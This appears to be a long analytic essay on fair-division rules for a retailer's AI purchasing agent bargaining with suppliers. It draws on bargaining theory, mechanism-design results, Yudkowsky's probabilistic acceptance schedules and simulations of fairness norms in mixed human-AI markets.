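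A defender of Nash could reply that 33.3 units already give the supplier 58% of the utility it would get from all 100, while the retailer gets 67% of its own maximum. An equal split of the money would give them 71% and 50%, which looks unfair to the retailer. This argument has some force between two people, but little when one side is a large company and the rule exists to protect the other.

An egalitarian split of utility would be worse still, because it depends on the unit of account. If the parties count the surplus as 100 units, setting √x equal to 100 − x gives the supplier 90.5% of it. If they count the same surplus as 1 unit, setting √x equal to 1 − x gives the supplier 38%. Equalizing gains in money, which means halving the surplus, avoids this problem and is the better choice for a rule meant to protect cautious people.

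### How much value a fair split can cost

A fair split can also reduce the total value of a deal. In 2011, Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis introduced a measure of this loss called the price of fairness. It is the difference between the largest total utility any deal could produce and the total under the fair rule, divided by the largest total.

They proved that when two parties have equal maximum gains, the Nash solution never loses more than 8.6% of the total. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (2025) lowers this limit to 6.7% and shows that the loss can be that large. For the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, the limit is one ninth, or 11.1%. Actual losses may be much smaller. In the square-root example, with each side's utility from the full 100 units counted as 1, the Nash solution loses about 0.5% and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution 1.1%. If both sides value every unit of money equally,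 the loss is zero, because a 50–50 split adds up to the same total as a 90–10 split.

The losses can be much bigger when one side has far more at stake and the parties can't compensate each other in cash. Suppose full control of the delivery schedule is worth 1,000 to the retailer or 100 to the supplier, and a compromise gives each a share of its own figure. The Nash solution splits control equally, which is worth 500 to the retailer and 50 to the supplier. The total is 550 instead of 1,000, a loss of 45%. According to the formula in *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness*, this is the largest possible loss when one side's maximum is ten times the other's, and the largest possible loss approaches 50% as the gap widens.

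The agent could avoid this loss by paying the supplier for control of the schedule. The retailer would gain 1,000 from the schedule and could give the supplier 500 in cash, ten times what the supplier gets from the compromise. A designer should therefore let the agent trade money for other terms, and apply the fair split to the whole contract instead of to each clause.

### When neither side knows the other's limit

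All these calculations assume that somebody knows what a deal is worth to both sides. In the earlier example of a misreported limit, the retailer's agent lowered the price by understating the most it would pay. Suppliers can similarly overstate their costs. When both sides do this, they lose deals that would have benefited both.

*Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (Chatterjee and Samuelson, 1983) studies a procedure in which the buyer and seller each submit a sealed price. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint of the two prices. This splits the surplus equally when both sides submit their true limits.

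Suppose the supplier's cost and the value of the goods to the retailer are each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and each side knows only its own figure. If a retailer that values the goods at 80 faces an honest supplier, its expected gain is 16 if it offers 80 and 21.3 if it offers 53. With the lower offer, it loses the deals with suppliers whose costs are above 53, but those would have brought it little, and it pays less in all the others. The supplier has a similar reason to ask for more than its cost.

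The two sides are in an equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing its strategy alone, when the supplier asks for 25 plus two thirds of its cost and the retailer offers 8.3 plus two thirds of its value. If the cost is 20 and the value 80, the supplier asks for 38.3, the retailer offers 61.7, and they trade at 50. If the cost is 40 and the value 60, the supplier asks for 51.7 and the retailer offers 48.3, so they don't trade and lose a surplus of 20. They trade only when the value exceeds the cost by at least 25.

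People do seem to bargain this way. *Strategic Play and Adaptive Learning in the Sealed-Bid Bargaining Mechanism* (1998) reports experiments in which individual buyers and sellers bargained for 50 rounds, and their prices matched Chatterjee and Samuelson's equilibrium well.

A simpler alternative is a fixed price that each side can only accept or refuse. Neither side then has a reason to misstate its limit, but a price of 50 rules out every deal in which both limits are above 50 or both are below it. For example, if the cost is 10 and the value is 45, the parties would trade under the sealed-price procedure but not at the fixed price. The table compares average gains over all meetings, including those in which no worthwhile deal exists.

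| Procedure | Worthwhile deals made | Average total gain | Supplier's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed prices, both sides honest | 100% | 16.7 | 8.3 |
| Sealed prices, both sides misstate | 56% | 14.1 | 7.0 |
| Fixed price of 50 | 50% | 12.5 | 6.3 |
| Sealed prices, only the supplier misstates | 67% | 14.8 | 11.1 |

On a scale from 0 to 1, the total gains in the first three rows are 1/6, 9/64 and 1/8. The sealed-price procedure therefore achieves 84% of the possible gains and the fixed price 75%. Both achieve a larger share of the possible gains than of the possible deals, because the deals they miss tend to be less valuable.

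Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no procedure can save every worthwhile deal without a subsidy from an outsider. Their theorem covers a buyer and a seller whose limits are independent and can fall anywhere in two overlapping ranges, and who take part only if they don't expect to lose by it.

A procedure can remove the incentive to lie by making the price each side faces independent of its own report. The retailer pays the supplier's reported cost, and the supplier receives the retailer's reported value. Both then report honestly, and each gains the whole surplus. But the deal creates that surplus only once, so an outsider has to cover the gap between the two payments, which averages 16.7 units per meeting. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no procedure can complete every worthwhile deal with a smaller subsidy, and that without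 a subsidy no procedure can beat the 84% achieved by sealed prices in this example. A regulator who sees some good deals fail under a fair-split rule therefore can't conclude that the rule is badly designed.

The bottom row of the table shows the results if a regulator can check the agent's limit but not the supplier's. The agent always submits its true value, and the supplier's best response is to ask for two thirds of its cost plus 33.3. Total gains rise to 89% of the maximum, which exceeds Myerson and Satterthwaite's bound because their theorem assumes both sides are free to lie. The supplier's average gain rises from 7.0 to 11.1, while the retailer's falls from 7.0 to 3.7. Checking only the agent therefore protects the supplier and lets more deals go through, but the retailer has good reason to resist it.

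The theorem also has exceptions that matter for purchasing. If everyone knows that suppliers' costs are between 20 and 40 and that the goods are worth between 60 and 90 to the retailer, any fixed price from 40 to 60 allows every deal to go through. McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, notes that full efficiency may be possible when the parties can vary the quantity, as they can in many supply contracts. He also notes that losses per trader shrink in markets with many buyers and sellers. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, found that full efficiency may also be possible when the value of money to a person depends on how much they already have.

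McAfee's main result is that if the median buyer's value is higher than the median seller's cost, any fixed price between the two achieves at least half of the possible gains. The losses also tend to be proportionally largest where there was little to gain. A fixed price is therefore reasonable for routine goods with predictable costs. It suits specialized work less well, because one supplier's costs may be several times another's.

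### What the designer has to observe

Each formula is usable only if the designer can get the information it requires, from sources that the parties can't easily distort.

| Rule | What the designer must know |
|---|---|
| Equal division of the total | The contract's total value, and that neither fallback exceeds half of it |
| Equal division of the surplus (egalitarian in money) | The total value and both fallbacks |
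| Egalitarian in utility | Both fallbacks, the possible deals, and each side's utility on a common scale |
| Nash | Both fallbacks, the possible deals, and each side's attitude to risk |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | The same as for Nash, including the most each side could gain |
| Fixed price | The typical range of suppliers' costs and of the goods' value to the retailer |

The retailer's fallback is probably the easiest of these to check. The agent needs a limit on what it will pay, and an inspector can compare that limit with quotes from other suppliers. A supplier's fallback depends on its costs and its other customers, which the retailer doesn't see and the supplier may exaggerate.

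Attitudes to risk are even harder to estimate. A designer could offer suppliers choices between certain and uncertain payments, but Nash's formula would give a better price to suppliers who seemed more willing to take risks, so cautious suppliers would learn to hide their caution.

A fixed price needs no information about any particular supplier. Someone still has to find a good price and change it when costs change, but they can use suppliers' acceptances and refusals as evidence. If nearly all suppliers refuse a price that is below what the goods are worth to the retailer, the price is too low. *Tight Regret Bounds for Fixed-Price Bilateral Trade* (2026) analyzes how to choose such prices over many rounds of trade, in settings that range from independent costs and values to ones that an adversary selects.

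## Deciding how a fixed-split agent answers unequal demands

Suppose the designer has chosen an equal split and has a good estimate of the surplus. The retailer's agent offers a supplier 50 of the 100 units, and the supplier asks for 60. The agent can refuse, give in, or accept such demands some of the time. If the supplier asks for only 40, the agent should still give 50, because otherwise the rule would protect only people who already know what to ask for.

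An agent that always refuses unequal demands keeps demands down among suppliers who learn from experience, because they get nothing by asking for 60. But it makes no allowance for mistakes or small disagreements, so a supplier who sincerely thinks its fair share is 51 loses the contract, just like one who demands 90. An agent that always gives in saves every contract, but suppliers soon learn to ask for 60, then 70, then nearly everything, and the retailer stops using the agent.

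### Accepting some of the time

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a middle course in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013). An agent can accept an unfair deal if the other side gets less than it would from a fair one. In his example, two agents get 8 each if they fail to cooperate and 12 each if they cooperate fully. One insists that 13 for itself and 11 for its partner would be fairer. If the partner agreed, other agents would have a reason to adopt ideas of fairness that favor them. But the partner can safely accept 10 for itself and 11 for the insistent agent. Both do better than 8, and the insistent agent still gets less than the 12 it turned down.

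*Ultimatum Game* (Yudkowsky, 2016) adds probabilities, which the post doesn't mention. In the game, one player proposes a division of $10 and the other can only accept or refuse. A responder who thinks $5 is fair accepts an offer of $4 about 83% of the time. The proposer, who would keep $6, then expects $4.98, slightly less than the $5 from an equal split.

The retailer's agent should accept a supplier's demand for d units with a probability below 50/d. For a demand of 60, the limit is 50/60, or 83%. If the agent accepts 80% of the time, the supplier expects 48 units and the retailer 32, and together they lose an average of 20. For a demand of 70, the limit is 71%. The table shows one possible schedule, which leaves the supplier slightly worse off with each increase in demand.

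| Supplier's demand | Acceptance must be below | Agent accepts | Supplier expects | Retailer expects | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | no limit | 100% | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 55 | 91% | 90% | 49.5 | 40.5 | 10 |
| 60 | 83% | 80% | 48 | 32 | 20 |
| 70 | 71% | 65% | 45.5 | 19.5 | 35 |
| 80 | 63% | 55% | 44 | 11 | 45 |

If every supplier understood the schedule and agreed that 50 was fair, nobody would ask for more and the agent would never refuse. The losses come only from suppliers who don't know the rule or don't agree with it. With them, the agent does much better than one that always refuses, which would lose all 100 units each time.

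People also refuse low offers, and more harshly than the fixed-split agent does. The table below gives acceptance rates that Yudkowsky quotes from an experiment with $10 at stake, and adds the proposer's expected payoff from each offer.

| Offer | People who accept | Proposer expects |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | 96% | $4.80 |
| $4 | 79% | $4.74 |
| $3 | 45% | $3.15 |
| $2 | 27% | $2.16 |
| $1 | 20% | $1.80 |

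Offering $4 costs the proposer almost nothing, but offering $3 costs a third of the expected gain. Yudkowsky suggests that a penalty this steep may make sense when some responders are soft. Suppose the retailer's agent accepted demands of 70 with a probability of 70%, so that suppliers expected 49. If more than one buyer in 14 accepted them 90% of the time, and suppliers couldn't tell which buyers these were, demanding 70 from everyone would bring in more than 50 on average. At the 65% acceptance rate in the schedule above, more than one buyer in four would have to be soft. The right acceptance rate therefore depends partly on how other firms' agents behave.

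### How suppliers could get around it

The calculation assumes that a refusal is final. If a supplier can come back and ask for 50 after being refused 60, it expects 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 50 = 58 from asking for 60 first. Asking for 60 is then worthwhile if it has any chance of success.

Readers raised this problem in the discussion of Mikhail Samin's *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* (2024). Samin answered that the agent could reject every opening demand, keep making counteroffers until the other side stopped changing its demand, and apply the probabilities only to the last demand. But one reader pointed out that people sometimes have good reasons to return with a better offer. A supplier may have tried another customer and found less interest than it expected, or the price of steel may have fallen. An agent can't easily tell that supplier from one that was bluffing. The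 agent could reopen talks only when something checkable had changed, such as the steel price, but it would still lose some good contracts.

A supplier might also go to another retailer. If that retailer's agent follows the same schedule, a supplier that demands 60 units from each in turn expects to get 57.6 units. The chance of selling to the second retailer is part of the supplier's fallback, so the designer has to subtract its value before deciding what counts as a 50-unit share. Yudkowsky gives the same warning about other opportunities in the 2013 post.

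Even when a refusal is final and there is no other buyer, suppliers may not notice that asking for more than their fair share lowers their average earnings. A supplier with three contracts a year who always asks for 60 has a 51% chance of getting all three. If it does, it earns 180 units instead of 150 and sees no evidence that the demand was a mistake. Yudkowsky's argument is about parties who can predict each other's behavior, and most suppliers can't do that from their own experience, so the retailer would have to publish the schedule.

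For small suppliers, a smaller order at the supplier's price is usually better than a lottery, which leaves their contracts to chance even if the schedule is published. If the surplus is proportional to the quantity, answering a demand of 60 with an order 80% as large gives the supplier 48 units and the retailer 32. These match the lottery's averages, and nobody goes without a contract. This is closer to the 2013 proposal, in which both sides accept a worse deal for certain. This approach fails if the supplier can sell the other 20% elsewhere at the same high price, but a supplier who could do that wouldn't have needed much protection.

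Large suppliers can also exploit an agent that makes exceptions for sellers unable to lower their demands. A manufacturer might send a sales program that has no authority to go below 60, then say that nothing can be done. If the agent made an exception, it would soon meet many such programs. Yudkowsky advises treating a demand from a machine designed not to concede like any other unfair demand, while accepting limits that nobody chose. The cost of raw materials is one such limit, and it belongs in the calculation of the surplus.

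The supplier can use the same strategy. A trade association could publish its own schedule, built around a fair share of 60, under which its members would often refuse to sell for less. One of Samin's critics objects that each side has the same reason to make its strategy independent of the other's, so the theory doesn't determine who will give way. In this market the retailer is likely to prevail because, as Schelling noticed, dealing with many parties makes a refusal more credible.

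### When the supplier honestly disagrees

A supplier who asks for 60 may believe that 60 is fair. The two sides may also disagree about whether to divide the total or the surplus. In the earlier contract, with fallbacks of 10 for the supplier and 40 for the retailer, half the total gives the supplier 50 and half the surplus gives it 35. Most people would consider half the total a reasonable request, but an agent that splits the surplus treats it as a claim to a gain of 40 when 25 would be fair. To make that request unprofitable, the agent has to refuse it more than 37.5% of the time.

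*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) describes normative disagreement, in which both sides want a deal but follow different principles for choosing among the deals that would benefit them both. In one of the paper's games, two players get nothing unless they choose the same option. One option gives them 4 and 1, and the other gives them 2 each. Someone who wants the largest total prefers the first, and someone who wants equality prefers the second. Tossing a coin between the options gives them 3 and 1.5 on average, which is the Nash solution because it has the largest product of the two players' payoffs. Two players who insist on different choices get nothing, even though each choice has a respectable argument behind it.

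The researchers trained pairs of AI agents and then matched agents from different pairs. In games with one obvious way to cooperate, the newly matched agents usually cooperated. In games like the one above, they did slightly worse if they had learned the same idea of fairness and much worse if they had learned different ones. In a more complicated game of collecting coins on a grid, some agents mistook a partner's attempt to follow a different fairness principle for cheating and punished it. A purchasing agent could make the same mistake with the supplier who asks for half the total.

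Stastny and colleagues built agents with a list of acceptable principles. When such an agent meets a partner that follows a different principle, it picks again from its list, and it punishes only behavior it recognizes as cheating. Deals failed only when the two agents' lists had no principle in common.

This flexibility can be exploited, because an agent willing to follow either of two principles ends up following whichever one a less flexible partner insists on. If the retailer's agent accepted either an equal split of the total or an equal split of the surplus, every supplier would choose the one that paid it more. The supplier with a fallback of 10 would ask to split the total and get 50 instead of 35. A supplier with a fallback of 40, facing a retailer with a fallback of 10, would ask to split the surplus and get 65 instead of 50.

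The designer can limit the damage by fixing in advance which principle applies to which contracts. For example, the agent could accept half the total only when the supplier has the weaker fallback. This costs the retailer 15 units in the example above, but the money goes to the people the rule is meant to protect. The agent would still need a good estimate of both fallbacks. Stastny and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that each agent knows the other's payoffs, but a retailer and its suppliers rarely do.

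Another way to reduce the loss from disagreement is to let each side's idea of fairness limit what the other receives. Stuart Armstrong suggested this in reply to Yudkowsky's 2013 post. If the retailer thinks a 50–50 split is fair and the supplier thinks 60–40 in its own favor is fair, the supplier gets the 50 the retailer thinks it deserves and the retailer gets the 40 the supplier thinks it deserves. This loses 10 units instead of the schedule's 20, and the supplier gains nothing by exaggerating.

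Under Armstrong's scheme, a bargainer doesn't lose anything by exaggerating either, which another reader saw as a danger. A supplier with a grudge could declare that the retailer deserves 5 and still receive 50. In Yudkowsky's version, each step away from fairness lowers the payoff of the person who takes it. Adding a small penalty to Armstrong's scheme would do the same but create slightly more waste. Some waste is hard to avoid, since Armstrong had earlier proved that no bargaining solution can always avoid waste and also give people no reason to misrepresent what they want.

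If most suppliers of some part keep asking for 60, the agent's estimate of the surplus may be wrong. But if the agent moved its fair point whenever it met enough high demands, suppliers could again exploit it by asking for more. After a run of refusals, the designer should look at those suppliers' costs and change the estimate only if the costs justify it.

### Whether fair agents change how others bargain

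So far the agent has dealt with one supplier at a time. If people copy what works for others, a few fair agents might also change how people treat one another. Researchers have mostly studied this with the ultimatum game from Yudkowsky's example, in which the proposer makes one offer and both players get nothing if the receiver refuses it.

Some evidence suggests that people offer more when they expect refusals. In *Evolution of Collective Fairness in Hybrid Populations of Humans and Agents*, Santos, Pacheco and colleagues (2019) asked people online to propose a division to a group of four or nine others. People offered more when every member had to accept the offer than when one acceptance was enough. The researchers then built a model in which people copy successful strategies. In the model, adding a few agents programmed to make fair offers and refuse unfair ones helped fairness to last,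 even when offers needed few acceptances.

In that model, everybody proposes in some rounds and receives in others. *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues, 2026) models more permanent roles, like those of a retailer and its suppliers. Its simulated market has 100 human proposers and 100 human receivers. Proposers offer either 50 or 10 out of 100. Strict receivers accept nothing below 50, while easy receivers also accept 10. From time to time, someone compares earnings with another member of the same group, human or AI, and may copy that member's strategy. A setting called the strength of selection determines how closely copying follows earnings. At the strongest setting, people almost always copy those who earn more and almost never those who earn less. Occasionally, someone tries a different strategy at random.

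The researchers added three kinds of AI agent. Generous proposers offer 50 to everyone. Strict receivers refuse everything below 50. Predicting proposers work out what each receiver would accept, and offer 50 to strict receivers and 10 to easy ones.

| AI agents added | When copying is nearly random | When people almost always copy higher earners |
|---|---|---|
| Generous proposers | One makes human proposers fair, but not all receivers strict | No number tested works |
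| Strict receivers | One makes both groups fair | About 58 needed |
| Predicting proposers | One makes full fairness more likely | About 8 needed |

The payoffs explain why generous proposers fail. A human proposer who offers 50 always keeps 50. One who offers 10 keeps 90 if the receiver is easy and nothing if the receiver is strict, so low offers earn more on average when more than 56% of receivers are easy. Generous AI proposers don't change that threshold or make receivers stricter, because they pay strict and easy receivers the same 50, and easy receivers also collect 10 from every low offer.

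Strict AI receivers work by making low offers fail more often. If all 100 human receivers are easy and there are 80 strict AI receivers, 56% of receivers are easy, and low and fair offers earn the same. With more than 80 strict AI receivers, fair offers earn more, and human proposers switch to them.

These payoffs also suggest that 58 strict AI receivers are too few for a market that starts out completely unfair. With 58 of them and no strict human receivers, a low offer still earns an average of 57, against 50 for a fair one. Fair offers earn more only once at least 13 of the 100 human receivers are also strict. Song and colleagues also report that 20 strict receivers and 38 generous proposers do as well as 58 strict receivers, although low offers in that market would earn 75 if all the human receivers were easy. A regulator can rely more on the direction of the result than on the numbers.

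An agent that protects the retailer's suppliers by offering them 50 is a generous proposer. Those suppliers get 50 each time they deal with it, and it fails in this model only in the sense that rival buyers have no reason to copy it. The way to change the rivals' behavior in this model is to have strict agents bargain for suppliers. Each time these agents refuse a low offer, they also help suppliers who bargain for themselves.

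Those refusals cost suppliers money, though. In a market where every buyer offers 10, a supplier with a strict agent gets nothing while its neighbors get 10. The AI receivers in the model can keep refusing indefinitely because they don't need the money. Real suppliers would need compensation, or a way to adopt strict agents all at once.

An agent that refuses only some of the time is less able to change how people bargain in such a market. Cimpeanu and Stewart (2023), in *Fairness and Deception in Human Interactions with Artificial Agents*, modelled agents that take part in about a tenth of encounters and are more likely to accept higher offers. People can't tell these agents from humans, so someone who offers more to improve their chances with the agents also gives more to every human counterpart, most of whom would have taken less. By the model's equation, offering more is worthwhile only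 if the agents' chance of acceptance rises by roughly 13 percentage points for each additional 1% of the sum offered. The retailer's agent becomes only 2 points more likely to accept for each unit that a supplier lowers its demand between 60 and 50. That is enough to discourage high demands from suppliers who know they are dealing with the agent, but far too little to change how people bargain in general.

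An agent that adapts its offers to each person can also damage bargaining between people, even when its designer means well. Cimpeanu and Stewart's agents try to offer exactly the least that the other person would accept, so people gain by raising their minimum. In some runs, people raised it so far that they rejected all of one another's offers and reached deals only with the agents. This did not happen when the researchers centered the agents' acceptance curve on an equal split instead of on an offer of 25%.

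### Agents that predict what people will accept

Song and colleagues' predicting proposers also adapt their offers to each person, and they seem to be the most efficient way to spread fairness. They succeed where generous proposers fail because they reward strictness. Each one offers a strict receiver 50 and an easy receiver 10, so a strict receiver gains 40 more. But a strict receiver loses 10 for each human proposer who makes a low offer. If all 100 human proposers do so, the strict receiver loses 1,000 in total, and 25 predicting proposers are needed to offset the loss.

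The reported number of predicting proposers, eight, is lower than the payoffs would suggest, as was the reported number of strict receivers. With eight predicting proposers, strict receivers earn more than easy ones only if more than 68 of the 100 human proposers already make fair offers. Eight such agents might help to preserve a fair market, but the payoffs give little reason to expect them to create one.

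They are also less reliable. Song and colleagues varied the two offers, the strength of selection and the number of agents. With generous proposers and strict receivers, the market was fair almost all the time in about 88% of the combinations. With predicting proposers, the figure was about 50%. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the first set of combinations included up to 100 agents of each of two kinds, and the second had only one kind. But the payoffs give a reason to expect some failures. If the fair offer is 40 and the low offer 30, a strict agent gains only 10 when a predicting proposer makes the fair offer, but loses 30 each time it refuses a low one. It would take 300 agents for strictness to be worthwhile, and the researchers tested at most 100.

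The larger problem is how these agents treat people before the market becomes fair. Imagine 25 AI buyers in a market with 100 human buyers who all offer 10. An easy supplier averages 18 per deal if the AI buyers are generous, but only 10 if they predict what each supplier will accept. A strict supplier averages 10 in both cases, because it refuses every human buyer's offer. The predicting agents therefore make strictness competitive only by reducing the easy supplier's average by 8. Song and colleagues describe this as sanctioning receivers with low thresholds.

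That may be reasonable if people accept low offers out of habit, as everyone in the model does, because they can copy a stricter neighbor and start getting 50. But a workshop that accepts 10 because it has no other buyer and has wages to pay on Friday can't do the same, so the agent would keep offering it 10. The suppliers who would accept least are often those with the weakest fallbacks or the greatest fear of losing a contract. A protective rule is meant for them, but a predicting agent would treat them the same way as an agent designed to exploit them.

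The model also assumes that the agents predict perfectly, and no people took part in the study. Mistakes would weaken the incentive to be strict, because the agents would sometimes offer 10 to strict suppliers, who would refuse, and 50 to easy ones. If one prediction in five were wrong, it would take about 46 agents instead of 25 to make it worthwhile to be strict in a market that starts out unfair. Suppliers might also learn to pretend to be strict. An agent that offers 50 to everyone avoids both problems, and a supplier loses nothing by letting it see how badly they need the contract.

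## Deciding whether to slow the agent's revisions

A regulator who can't estimate the surplus can't check whether it was split equally, and might prefer to cap how often the agent can revise its demand. The retailer's agent could demand what it liked but change its demand only once a year, which would give suppliers time to learn how to deal with it. But the slower side of a market often ends up with the larger share, so a cap can cost suppliers money.

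In the market described earlier, suppliers drifted toward asking for 4 of the 10 units because they adapted while the buyers did not. If the retailer's agent adapts and the suppliers do not, the agent drifts toward asking for 4, and suppliers then do best to ask for 6. A cap strict enough to make the agent adapt more slowly than the suppliers would cause the suppliers to drift toward 4 instead.

### How the stakes change the direction

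O'Connor found that learning faster is a disadvantage in some bargains and an advantage in others, depending on how unequal the possible splits are. A fast learner adjusts its demand while the other side's demands still vary widely, so the outcome depends on which demand does best against that mix. O'Connor explains this in words, and a short calculation roughly quantifies it.

If the low demand is L, the high demand is 10 − L. Assuming the other side makes low, equal and high demands equally often, a low demand earns L because it is always compatible with the other side's. A high demand is compatible only with a low one, which the other side makes a third of the time, so it earns (10 − L)/3 on average. The two earn the same when L is 2.5. A fast learner leans toward the low demand when L is above 2.5, which benefits the slower side, and toward the high demand when L is below 2.5.

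| Low and high demands | Low earns | Equal split earns | High earns | Side that speed favored in O'Connor's simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 9 | 1 | 3.33 | 3 | Faster |
| 2 and 8 | 2 | 3.33 | 2.67 | Faster |
| 3 and 7 | 3 | 3.33 | 2.33 | Slower |
| 4 and 6 | 4 | 3.33 | 2 | Slower |
| 4.5 and 5.5 | 4.5 | 3.33 | 1.83 | Slower |

The threshold fits all five games, but O'Connor ran no simulations between 2 and 3, and puts the switch at 3 in models where people learn by imitation. The last column is based on simulations in which the faster side was a minority that met the other group more often.

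The equal-split column shows why the two effects differ in strength. Asking for 5 always yields more than asking for the high amount, so at very unequal stakes a fast learner mostly ends up at 5. If one side imitates for ten rounds with demands of 2, 5 and 8 while the other keeps its demands fixed, 90% of the imitating side ask for 5, and the other side then does best by also asking for 5. In O'Connor's simulations of these games, the equal split was always the most likely result, and the faster side's advantage was much smaller than the slower side's when L was 4.5.

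If the retailer and its suppliers are likely to end up somewhere between 60–40 and 40–60, revising quickly costs the agent money, so a cap on revisions would protect the retailer. If the realistic alternatives to an equal split are 80–20 and 20–80, a cap might help the suppliers, but only a little.

A very strict cap may also do little more than a moderate one. O'Connor ran the imitation model with one side adapting up to ten times as fast as the other, and found a limit to how far a difference in speed could shift the odds. The simulations with remembered demands had no such limit.

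### Caution, suspicion and costly failures

These results assume that people value every unit equally and start with no particular expectations. When O'Connor relaxed each assumption, the advantage moved toward the slower side.

O'Connor represented caution by making each extra unit worth less to a person than the one before. Under the formula in O'Connor's simulations, the threshold falls from 2.5 to about 1.1, so a cautious fast learner prefers the low demand to the high one in nearly every game. Consistent with this, caution turned the faster side's small advantage into a disadvantage in the simulations with demands of 2, 5 and 8.

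This weakens the case for a cap, because the suppliers are probably more cautious than the agent. Suppose the unequal outcomes are 80–20 and 20–80. An agent that values every unit equally leans toward the larger share if it is the faster side. If a cap makes the suppliers the faster side, they lean toward the smaller share. An equal demand is still the best choice for each of them against an even mix, but if the market does become unequal, the agent is more likely to get the larger share whether or not it is the faster side.

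Speed matters less when bargainers have more demands to choose from. With nine possible demands, from 1 to 9, O'Connor found a small advantage for the faster side. Demands of 4 and 6 earn the same against an even mix of demands, so a weak effect isn't surprising. Caution reversed the advantage here too. Under caution, O'Connor's formula has demands of 3 and 4 earning more than any higher demand.

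Suspicion had a larger effect. O'Connor let people open with the high demand when they first met someone from the other group, and varied how often they did so. With demands of 3, 5 and 7 and a 90% majority, the share of runs in which the majority got the larger share rose from 20% to about 85% as hostile openings became more common. With demands of 2, 5 and 8, the faster side again lost its advantage, because asking for 8 beats asking for 2 only if more than a quarter of the other side asks for 2, and few people do that in a hostile market.

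Whether to slow the agent also depends on how much the two sides lose if the negotiation fails. Amadae and Watts (2022), in *Red Queen and Red King Effects in cultural agent-based modeling*, simulated 200 people who could either press for a prize or give way. If two people both gave way, they shared the prize. If only one pressed, that person took all of it, and if both pressed, they shared the loss from a conflict. The larger and slower group tended to win when that loss was large, and the smaller and faster group when it was small. Someone who expects half of the other side to press should give way if the loss from a conflict is more than twice the prize. A failed negotiation that leaves a factory idle for a season resembles a conflict with a large loss, so slowing the agent there would tend to help the retailer.

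### What happened when people played

Mohseni, O'Connor and Rubin (2019), in *On the emergence of minority disadvantage*, tested the Red King effect on 112 people in 14 sessions. Each session split eight people into groups of six and two, and people bargained only with members of the other group. Over 100 rounds, each member of the small group played every round, while each member of the large group played about 33. Nobody knew that the groups existed. People could ask only for 4 or 6, because the researchers left out the equal split to avoid its strong psychological pull. Everyone received $7 plus their average winnings from five randomly chosen rounds.

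In the first 20 rounds, both groups asked for 4 about equally often. In the last 20, the small group asked for 4 69% of the time and the large group 50%. The sessions varied widely. In one, the small group asked for 4 every time near the end and the large group only 8% of the time. In another, the large group yielded more than twice as often as the small one.

The small group made more low demands in nine of the 14 sessions, and a result of at least nine would occur by chance about one time in five. The size of the gaps gives stronger evidence, with a p-value of 0.04 when counting only differences in the predicted direction, though counting both directions would roughly double it. Mohseni and colleagues call the result "suggestive rather than conclusive", since an experiment of this size would miss a real effect as large as the one they observed 42% of the time.

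Members of the large group often kept asking for 4 even when the small group had mostly given way. The researchers suggest that these members disliked taking more than their partners or didn't want to risk getting nothing. A purchasing agent would have neither concern unless someone built it in, so it might take fuller advantage of suppliers who give way. But real suppliers can ask for an equal split, and many would. No one in the experiment faced a limit on changing their demands, and the small group learned faster only because it had more practice.

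In *The Map/Territory Relationship in Game-Theoretic Modeling of Cultural Evolution* (2023), the philosopher Tim Elmo Feiten doubts that the models have much to offer. Feiten considers three defenses: that their structure resembles real bargaining, that experiments confirm them, and that they show how discrimination could arise. Feiten argues that none of these gives the models strong support in their present form.

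That criticism is aimed at using the models to explain sexism and racism among academic collaborators. A regulator only needs some idea of whether a cap would help or hurt. If the models can't be trusted even for that, the case against caps is weaker, but there is no better evidence that slower agents are easier on people. The regulator would then have good reason to run the regional test described earlier before imposing a cap, and to look at real markets that already limit how often sellers can reprice.

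### Why the side with the longer memory gets more

A long record of deals also makes an agent steadier, which can win it a larger share. In Peyton Young's 1993 model, buyers and sellers each make their best reply to a sample of past deals, with occasional mistakes. *Perseverance, Information and Stochastically Stable Outcomes* (Agastya, 1994) restates Young's result that, over a very long time, the market is mostly near the split that mistakes are least likely to upset, and that this split gives more to the side that looks at more deals.

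Suppose demands move in steps of 5 units out of 100, the agent samples 60 deals and each supplier samples 20. At an equal split, a supplier who asks for 45 is sure to get it, while one who asks for 50 gets nothing from a buyer who has raised its demand to 55. Asking for 45 yields as much on average as asking for 50 once buyers have demanded 55 in 10% of the supplier's sample, or two of its 20 deals. The agent would need to see suppliers demand 55 in six of its 60 deals before asking for 45 did as well for it. Two mistaken demands close together are more common than six, so the market tends to shift in the agent's favor.

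The shift stops because the agent has more to lose as its share grows. At a 75–25 split, a supplier holds out until four of its 20 sampled buyers have asked for more, since it would lose a fifth of its income from the deal by giving way. The agent would also give way after four high demands, out of 60, because holding out would risk 75 units to save 5. Both sides are therefore equally easy to move.

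If the agent samples a deals and the suppliers sample b, and each side values every unit equally, the agent's share approaches a/(a + b). This is a weighted Nash solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains after raising each gain to the power of the number of deals that side samples. An agent that samples three times as many deals as the suppliers gets 75%. If the suppliers are also cautious, with the square-root utility used earlier, their share falls from 25% to about 14%.

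When members of a group have different memories, the one with the shortest memory determines the whole group's share, as O'Connor explains. If one supplier samples only five deals and the agent samples 60, the formula gives the agent 92%, even if every other supplier samples 20. Copies of the agent that share a record have no member with such a short memory, although a small shop that buys from the same suppliers might be that member for the buyers.

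These percentages describe where a market tends to be in the very long run. In O'Connor's simulations with occasional mistakes, a market that had settled on one convention was very unlikely to leave it, so a real market could stay at an equal split for longer than the retailer stays in business. People may also depart from conventions differently than Young's bargainers do. The experiment in *Conventional contracts, intentional behavior and logit choice* points to the egalitarian solution as the most likely long-run norm among four candidates, and that solution gives no extra weight to memory.

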